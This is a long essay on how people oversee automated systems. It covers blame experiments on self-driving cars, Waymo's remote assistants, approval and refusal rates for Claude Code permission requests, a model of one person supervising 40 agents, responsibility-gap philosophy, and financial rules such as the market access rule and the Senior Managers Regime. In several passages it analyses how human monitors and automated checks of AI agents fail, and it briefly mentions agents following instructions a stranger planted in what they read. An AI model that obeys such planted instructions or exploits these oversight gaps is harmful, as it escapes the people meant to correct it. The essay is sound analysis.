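Real cases differ in too many ways to show whether people blame humans because they are human. Edmond Awad and colleagues tried to isolate this effect in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2020. Participants recruited online read short descriptions of a car that kills a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver that could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants then rated how much blame each driver deserved and how much each had caused the death.

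In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver intervened, steering the car into the pedestrian. Only the second driver had made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. In the other kind, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made mistakes. Participants then blamed the machine less than the human, both when the machine was driving and the human was meant to supervise, as in Tempe, and when their roles were reversed.

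Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that governments should set safety standards instead of leaving them to jury verdicts. The Benavides verdict only partly supports their conclusion. The jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the carmaker, but it also reacted strongly to the carmaker's role, awarding $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors also heard weeks of evidence about the company's decisions, while participants in the experiment read a few sentences in which the machine's failure and the human's were equally clear.

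A later study by Niek Beckers and colleagues, *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), comes closer to Elish's concern. Participants judged crashes in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over at once. They recognized that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver. This is better evidence of a moral crumple zone than the earlier experiment because it separates how much control people thought the driver had from how much they blamed the driver.

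In other experiments, people blamed the machine more. Peng Liu and Yong Du, in *Blame attribution asymmetry in human-automation cooperation* (2022), ran four experiments with about a thousand participants. They described crashes of partly automated cars that were equivalent except for whether the automation or the human had caused them. Participants blamed the automation and its creators more than the human, and thought the victim should receive more compensation when the automation had caused the crash. This was partly because those crashes upset them more. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado reported something similar in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021). Their participants took account of how hard the situation was, but blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same mistake.

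Most of this disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. Franklin and colleagues compared a car that drives itself with a human who drives alone, so the car had no human occupant to share the blame. Liu and Du varied whether the human or the machine caused the crash, and their results do conflict with those of Awad and colleagues, who found that people treated a lone mistake by a machine much like one by a human. Neither Franklin's study nor Liu and Du's contradicts the narrower finding that a machine gets a smaller share of the blame when a human has also made a mistake. That finding matters most for supervised automation, because a supervisor who fails to catch the machine's error has nearly always made an error too, at least formally. The experiments can't show which division of blame is fair, since the stories are invented and nobody faces real punishment.

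### Being at fault and being the only one at fault

The idea of a moral crumple zone can be used to excuse people who don't deserve it. Vasquez watched television while in charge of a two-ton experimental vehicle. McGee reached for a phone at 62 mph. Each crash would probably have been avoided if they had been watching the road, which takes no special skill. If courts treated such people mainly as victims of bad design, they would weaken one of the few reasons a bored supervisor has to stay alert. Elish herself accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way.

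Blaming a person who was at fault is different from blaming only that person. Shares of compensation have to add up to 100 percent, so the more the driver owes, the less the manufacturer does. Moral blame isn't divided this way. If an operator ignores the road and a manager ignores recordings of operators doing so, each could have prevented the death, and neither is less at fault because the other was too. Criminal law works in much the same way, so Arizona's prosecutors could consistently have charged both Vasquez and Uber, or only Uber. The complaint about Tempe is therefore best directed at the decision not to charge Uber, which needs its own defense, rather than the decision to charge Vasquez.

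There is a case for not prosecuting Uber. Convicting a company of homicide requires proof that its conduct was criminal, and a poor safety culture may not meet that standard. Uber also faced some consequences. It paid the family, Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and it closed its self-driving operation in the state, where about 300 people lost their jobs. It then made several changes that Vasquez had no power to make: it restored the second operator, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and changed its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

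A rule requiring a designated responsible human for each test car would have left open who that person should be. At the time of the crash, Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had given those duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. Naming Vasquez would have added little, since prosecutors charged her without such a rule. But naming the head of operations would have given someone with the power to put a second person back in the car a personal reason to do so before the crash.

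## Can one person supervise many fast machines?

Uber took the second person out of its test cars so that the same staff could run more of them. Robotaxi companies and people who use AI agents now have one person look after dozens of machines. This can work when the machines seldom need help and can wait safely until it arrives. It works badly when the person is supposed to notice mistakes, because people are poor at watching something that nearly always goes right, and software can finish many actions while someone is still checking the first.

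### The work that automation leaves to people

The problem is older than self-driving cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote mainly about people who run industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, often including emergencies. Operators then have to do the hard part of the job without the easy part that kept them in practice.

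An experienced operator can change a setting with only a few adjustments and bring the plant smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge warned that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. They would also be taking over when something had already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual, and they would know less about what the plant was doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

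A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, and then asks a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, and the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

She wanted to keep the operators, and suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift or practice on a simulator. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail in obvious ways. In her view, a system should shut itself down if doing so is cheap and simple. When a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't provide a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. *The ironies of automation still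 going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields that depend on technology, concluded that the machines had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

Her advice on shutdowns suits many AI agents, because pausing one halfway through rewriting a program usually does little harm, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft in flight. The difficulty for the supervisor is noticing in time that the agent needs pausing.

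### Half an hour of attention and half a second of warning

Bainbridge relied on vigilance studies by Norman Mackworth, who had people watch for rare signals over long periods. She concluded that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The Uber safety driver had this kind of job. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm isn't working.

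People also check less for themselves when a machine usually does it for them. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks, some with an automatic aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. The instruments showed every event correctly. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

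The driver of a partly automated car typically needs a few seconds to take over after a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a research review, gives an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with individual studies averaging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, possibly because trained test drivers were expecting trouble. Drivers also take longer to understand the situation on the road than to take hold of the wheel. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites one study in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, and another in which they understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds.

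Cars don't always give that much warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations that their automation could not handle. On average, the warnings came about half a second before the car left its lane. Even with only one car to supervise, a driver who relied on the warning would have had almost no chance of keeping the car in its lane, whoever was legally responsible. The code for autonomous ships calls for "ample time" for this reason.

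### Forty-three robotaxis for each assistant

Waymo has many more cars than remote assistants. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars:

3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43 cars per assistant

Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so each assistant had fewer than 43 on the road. By October, the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty, but each assistant may well cover more cars by then, because Waymo expects its cars to ask for help less often as the software improves. In China, the robotaxi company Pony.ai has gone from 20 cars per remote safety worker to 30, according to Huxiu's *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？*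 (2026).

These ratios are possible because the assistants answer questions from the cars instead of watching them continuously. Waymo described the arrangement in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey. A car that meets something ambiguous sends a question to a pool of assistants, and whoever is free and has the right training answers it, usually within seconds. The assistant might confirm what an object is or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the suggestion, and it often resolves the question before anyone replies. Assistants can't steer or brake the car, and the system isn't meant to help it avoid a collision. The nearest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained assistant move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. At the time of the letter, Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

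An assistant of this kind can't intervene in a mistake that the car doesn't recognize. The flight coordinators in the FAA's drone proposal would at least have a duty to oversee their aircraft. It would make little sense to hold one of Waymo's assistants responsible for everything 43 cars do, though it would be fair to hold them responsible for their advice.

A remote assistant's advice can make things worse. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted an assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt,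 and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. But the car had stopped correctly before consulting the assistant, and although it was able to reject bad advice, it did not reject this answer.

Sharing assistants also fails if many cars need them at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the spike in requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software.

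In an invented example, an assistant supervises 43 cars, each of which asks one question an hour. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the assistant has about 14 minutes of work an hour. If a power cut makes every car ask six questions an hour, the work rises to 86 minutes an hour, and the queue grows until the power returns. An average ratio of machines to people is therefore a poor guide to the workload in an emergency, when the same problem affects every machine at once.

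Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck remain safe even if no human assistant responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. The rule is sensible, but a car that waits safely can still block an ambulance. Waymo's main remedy in San Francisco was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they would request human help less often. This shortens the queue of requests by leaving more decisions to the software.

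The most useful number for judging these ratios is how often a car needs help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose it, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### How closely people watch coding agents

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on how people supervise software, because the companies that make them can record every approval. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

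To test how people respond to dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with vigilance research.

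A separate AI classifier that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The humans caught only six that the classifier had missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in them. The testers also worked in a test environment, and people may be more careful when their own projects are at risk. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the automatic check still misses 11 percent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

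Many users have stopped answering permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarized in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, found that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Instead of approving each step, they intervened when something looked wrong. That is probably a better use of their attention, at least while they have only one or two agents to watch.

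### Twice the code and fewer readers

Programmers have a second chance to catch an agent's mistakes, because a colleague normally reviews each proposed change to a program, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had told its engineers to double their output with AI. By the end, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90 percent of them.

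The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Yet the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. On the most favorable reading, the human reviews it lost had not been catching many problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, because their measures would miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also studied a single company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools. The results are evidence against the idea that a human reads everything an agent produces, but they don't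 show that the lack of human review harmed anyone.

Human review is also rarer for AI-written code elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of those without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. For "fleet operators", developers who direct many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low before they used these agents, so the agents can't account for the whole gap.

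*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp of programmers that sees human review as the bottleneck and another that wants humans accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company in the first camp, instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Critics reply that humans "own the merge button", meaning that a person should decide what goes into the product. Making that decision is a form of accountability, but a reviewer who approves code without reading it has not intervened.

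### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies, which cover decisions like who gets bail or public benefits. He found that they rely on people to correct an algorithm's errors and biases and to make up for its inflexibility, but according to the research he reviews, people can't do this reliably.

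The rules then do harm because they appear to protect people. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm more easily if a human formally has the final say, and the vendor and policymakers are held less accountable when it fails. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Green's complaint is that the promise of oversight helps get the system approved, before any accident happens. He would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to seek public approval for that case.

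Much of this applies to AI agents. A company that tells its customers a human supervises every agent may be offering reassurance without effective supervision, especially if that person sees 2,400 actions an hour. But Green's evidence is less discouraging for tasks where mistakes are easier to recognize. Someone reviewing a bail decision may never learn whether it was right, while someone supervising an agent can see that it is about to delete the customer database.

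The best reply to Green is that a person can oversee an agent without reading everything it does. Designers can make the agent stop at certain points, limit what it can do between them, and have a person check a sample of the rest. Claude Code already does some of this. Its automatic check never approves certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Green would presumably want evidence that such a design works before anyone relied on it, which is fair.

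### Forty agents and one supervisor

Suppose a company runs 40 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and asks one person to supervise them. Together the agents take 2,400 actions an hour:

3,600 seconds ÷ 2,400 actions = 1.5 seconds per action

If checking an action properly takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can check 120 an hour, or 5 percent of the total. Checking at random therefore catches one harmful action in 20, assuming the supervisor never takes a break and recognizes every harmful action they see. To check every action, they could supervise only two agents.

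The result changes if software picks out risky actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to strangers, and holds them until the supervisor has reviewed them. The table compares random checks with three hypothetical filters.

| What goes to the supervisor | Actions per hour | Share the supervisor can check | Harmful actions seen, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, checked at random | 2,400 | 5% | 5 |
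| 2.5% of actions, including 70% of the harmful ones | 60 | 100% | 70 |
| 5% of actions, including 90% of the harmful ones | 120 | 100% | 90 |
| 10% of actions, including 95% of the harmful ones | 240 | 50% | 47 or 48 |

The right filter lets one person see 18 times as many harmful actions with the same amount of work. The filter in the last row misses fewer harmful actions than the one above it, but it is worse because it flags more actions than one person can check. The half that person couldn't check would either go through unchecked or pile up, as the robotaxis' questions did in San Francisco.

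A supervisor who sees a harmful action may also fail to stop it. If the supervisor refused harmful actions only as often as Anthropic's testers did, the 90 in the table would fall to about 12, and the 5 from random checks to less than 1. A good filter can even make this failure more likely. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents take 2.4 harmful actions an hour, and about 118 of the 120 flagged actions are harmless. A supervisor who is right to approve 98 percent of what they see will soon get used to approving. It may be better for software to block the obvious dangers and for the human to make only a few larger decisions, such as whether to accept a plan.

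Random checks still have a use, because they can reveal a fault that keeps coming back. If an agent repeats the same mistake 59 times, a 5 percent sample has a 95 percent chance of including it at least once:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

A supervisor who checks only a sample of an agent's actions may find an error after most of the damage has happened. Sampling therefore suits small errors that someone can reverse, like a badly worded email. It's a poor defense against a single transfer of the company's savings. A firm limit works better there because it applies whether or not anyone is watching. If an agent needs approval to move more than $100, it can't lose the savings in one unapproved transfer, but it would also need a daily limit to stop it from losing them through many small ones.

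Someone other than the supervisor usually decides how many agents each person supervises, what the filter flags and how much an agent may spend. A supervisor given 40 agents and no filter could work without a mistake and still miss 19 out of 20 harmful actions.

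## Can someone accept responsibility in advance for a machine they will not control?

A supervisor who misses 19 out of 20 harmful actions because the company gave them 40 agents to watch has a good excuse when one of those actions hurts somebody. The engineers who built the agents may have one too, if they tested carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. Some philosophers think a person can close this responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does. Certain executives already take on something similar under criminal and financial law, though they mostly accept a duty to take precautions rather than responsibility for every outcome.

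### How a harm can leave nobody to blame

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues from three premises:

1. People are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying how it will behave. Someone who burns their house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.
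3. A machine that goes on learning while it works changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible. One of his examples is an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face this gap in responsibility.

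The weak point in Matthias's argument is the inference that people have no control over a particular act because they cannot predict it. An elevator company can foresee that some waits will be long and install a button that summons a technician. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter. It is the main matter for a designated responsible human, because most of what such a person can do comes before the harm.

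Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a stronger argument about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, without any malfunction, and asks who would be responsible. The programmers would be if they were negligent, but otherwise blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, like an officer who fires artillery that may land off target. Sparrow accepts holding the officer responsible on that basis for existing weapons, but thinks it becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer.

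Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to be blamed. He also holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that armies should not use such weapons, which is the option Matthias dismissed.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents. An agent has no legal personality, and neither its developer nor the user who wrote its instructions can predict its actions. It may make a mistake or follow instructions that a stranger has inserted into the material it reads. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) agrees that this is awkward for regulators, whose rules assume that companies can foresee and control the risks they create. But it maintains that regulators can still hold companies responsible. One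 way is to treat the agent as a tool that the company chose to use, knowing that it might fail.

### The careless do not escape

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a responsibility gap would appear. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. If it injures someone, she is to blame, however unpredictable the vehicle is. She is even more clearly to blame if she knew of a high risk and ignored it, or wanted the vehicle to hurt people. A gap can therefore exist only where everyone took due care. Königs doesn't rule that out, but he thinks those who believe in gaps have yet to describe a convincing case.

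Königs's argument also answers the fear that responsibility gaps would destroy deterrence. Careless people would still face blame, compensation claims and punishment, so they would still have a reason to be careful. This seems right, but it helps less when it is unclear who should have taken care, and Königs deliberately leaves aside harms to which many people contributed. If 100 people at a company worked on an agent, each may plausibly believe somebody else was checking the agent's access to customers' money. Naming one person for that check would be useful even if philosophers agreed there was no responsibility gap.

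Other philosophers reject the idea of a gap more firmly. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry about machines that carry more risk than is morally acceptable. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. That may well be true over decades, but an injured person can't use it to find out whom to ask for an explanation this week.

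### Signing a blank check

Someone might volunteer to answer for harm a machine causes, even if everyone was careful. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmers or the machine, but think he missed this option. They propose that a president or general accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever autonomous weapons do, as a condition of holding office. The officeholder would gain prestige and in return risk punishment for acts they did not cause. If nobody is willing to accept this responsibility, Champagne and Tonkens think the army should not deploy the weapons.

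Champagne and Tonkens compare a commander who signs to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job. They also expect the signature to make commanders more careful, since someone who is uneasy about a weapon has a strong reason not to use it. The comparison makes their proposal look slightly better than it is, because a captain can give the officers orders and relieve them of duty, whereas the weapons they have in mind can disobey.

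A signature probably can't make blame fair. The general deserves blame if she deployed the weapons carelessly, whether or not she signed anything, and signing a form didn't make her careless if she took every reasonable precaution. Kiener, who makes this objection, adds that it also applies to criminal punishment, which normally expresses blame. Consent can make it fair to demand money from someone who did nothing wrong, such as a person who guaranteed a loan for a friend who then defaulted. But a guarantor usually knows the size of the loan and isn't imprisoned for the friend's default.

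Kiener would let people take on a more limited obligation, which he calls answerability. They would have to explain what happened, and might also have to apologize, find out how the injured are doing and prevent it from happening again. People could accept answerability before or after the harm, as long as they had some part in developing or using the machine. It includes the explanation that accountability requires, but not the punishment. It would give the victim of an accident that was nobody's fault someone to talk to, but probably wouldn't deter anyone.

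Pressure from an employer is a more practical problem. Champagne and Tonkens say that someone forced to sign is not liable, and that whoever forced them arguably is. This covers threats, but it is less clear how it applies to a manager whose boss hints that her next promotion depends on accepting responsibility for 40 agents. A reasonable test would be whether she could refuse to deploy the agents, or switch them off, without losing her job. Shipmasters have legal protection of this kind, and Schiavi wants it for his human-of-record.

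Companies might also pay someone to take the blame. Suppose that proper safeguards for a fleet of agents would cost $5 million a year, and that someone with no say over the budget would accept the blame for an extra $200,000. A company that cared only about avoiding punishment would save $4.8 million by hiring that person, and the job would amount to a salaried moral crumple zone. Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that a new volunteer would step forward after each punishment. They reply that people learn from disasters, so volunteers should become harder to find. That is plausible for presidents and generals, whose disgrace would be public, but less so for an employee unknown outside the company.

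Finally, the signature means little if the institution doesn't punish its own people. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and disciplined nobody. Humans had decided to fire, so autonomy doesn't explain the lack of punishment.

### The grocery executive and the rats

American law has long punished some executives for violations they neither committed nor knew about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some were mislabeled or adulterated. The jury could not agree whether the company was guilty, but it convicted Dotterweich, and in 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had put the burden on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible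 relation to a public danger". This reasoning became known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

The Court explained its limits in *United States v. Park* in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 stores and 16 warehouses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him in 1970 about rats in a Philadelphia warehouse, and its inspectors later found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park replied that he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted and could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

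In upholding the conviction, the Court said that the public could expect great vigilance from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. This is close to what Champagne and Tonkens propose, because accepting the job also means accepting the risk of punishment. But unlike a blank check, the Court's rule does not require what is "objectively impossible". An executive can present evidence that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the power.

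Courts have read this defense narrowly. In 1976 a federal appeals court heard the case of a food company in Hawaii that had found birds getting into its warehouse and planned to put up a large wire cage. The cage was not ready when inspectors arrived. The court rejected the defense because a cage involved no new technology and the company could have built one earlier.

If a legislature extended the doctrine to AI agents, similar reasoning could apply to a manager who answers for one. Alice's head of customer success, for instance, could have blocked the agent's access to the charging function. The defense would be much stronger for an employee who had asked for that restriction and been overruled.

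The doctrine punishes people who intended no harm, which is easier to accept when the penalty is a $250 fine than when it is prison. Jack and Peter DeCoster, two owners of an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although they said they had not known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016, relying largely on evidence that they had been negligent in running the farms. Park, too, had been warned about conditions in Philadelphia before the Baltimore inspection. In practice, the doctrine has often punished people who could have done more, and Königs also thinks such people are to blame.

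### Who answers for a trading algorithm?

Financial firms have used software that trades without human approval for decades, and regulators have had to decide what to require of the people behind it. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. The broker must have controls that automatically block certain orders before they reach the exchange. These include orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier ones.

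Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the firm has reviewed its controls and that they comply with the rule. They vouch for the limits on the software but don't answer personally for each trade. Since 2017 the industry's own regulator, FINRA, has also required the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms, or for supervising that work day to day, to register and pass an exam.

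The European Union's rules, in force since January 2018, divide the work among more people. A person designated by senior management must authorize an algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. While the algorithm trades, the trader in charge and a separate risk-control team must both monitor it, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. When the firm reports a trade to the authorities, it identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. That entry may therefore contain only a code for an algorithm, in which case the authorities have to ask the firm which human is responsible for it.

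Five seconds is quick for a person, but an algorithm that sends hundreds of orders a second can send a thousand or more in that time. The human monitors are there to limit the damage after the automatic blocks have failed.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On the morning of August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest stock traders in the United States, began using new software to route its customers' orders. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers. That server still contained an old function, unused since 2003, and a signal meant for the new software switched it on. The function sent out orders without registering that the customers' requests had already been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight handled 212 customer orders and made around 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million:

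$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

Several people could have prevented or reduced this. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could stop trading. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

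The market access rule was already in force, so Knight's chief executive had to certify the controls. The SEC later found that his 2012 certification did not state that they complied with the rule. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC charged no individual. Knight survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, at great cost to the existing shareholders. It merged with another trading firm the following year.

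Knight's loss was about 38 times the penalty, so the company already had good reason to be careful. Its managers apparently did not know how exposed they were. If the chief executive had faced a greater personal threat, he might have asked whether the $2 million limit worked, and someone responsible for authorizing deployments, as the EU now requires, might have checked all eight servers. But one disaster can't show how often such people catch mistakes, because a mistake corrected before the market opens rarely becomes public. It also doesn't show that personal penalties fail, since the SEC never imposed any.

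### What Britain asks of senior bankers

Britain has gone furthest in assigning responsibilities inside financial companies to named people. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018, and for most other financial firms a year later.

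A regulator must approve each senior manager before they start. The firm has to submit a statement of what that person is responsible for, and larger firms must also produce a map that shows how the responsibilities fit together and leaves none unassigned. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalize the manager in charge of that area, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but removed that provision before the regime began. Firms must also certify every year that certain employees below the senior managers are fit for their jobs, including those who approve trading algorithms or monitor whether the algorithms comply with the rules.

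This avoids several problems with the blank check. A manager answers for a defined area and has a defense if they took reasonable steps. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two regulators, forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their employees, so a company can't promise to cover them. It could still pay a manager more for taking the risk, but the regulator can refuse to approve someone who is plainly unsuitable for the job.

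The case most relevant to software is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in April 2018. A sister company had built the system. Many customers could not use their accounts, and the disruption lasted until December. TSB paid them £32.7 million in compensation, and in 2022 the regulators fined it £48.65 million. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the sister company properly. In particular, he had relied on the company's assurances that it was ready without asking enough about their basis.

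The PRA fined Abarca for not asking questions that he could have asked months before the system failed, not for being unable to repair it himself on the day. His fine was about one six-hundredth of the bank's, but he had to pay it himself and the case damaged his reputation. The PRA's approach seems a workable model for holding someone responsible for an AI agent that another company supplies.

### Whether the regime has changed conduct

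In a December 2020 PRA evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. The FCA had found in 2019 that banks took the regime seriously, but that many had not adapted their training on its conduct rules to employees' actual jobs. Both findings suggest that firms have changed their procedures and that managers know what they are responsible for. But they are weak evidence about misconduct, because firms were telling their own regulator how well its policy worked, and the survey did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

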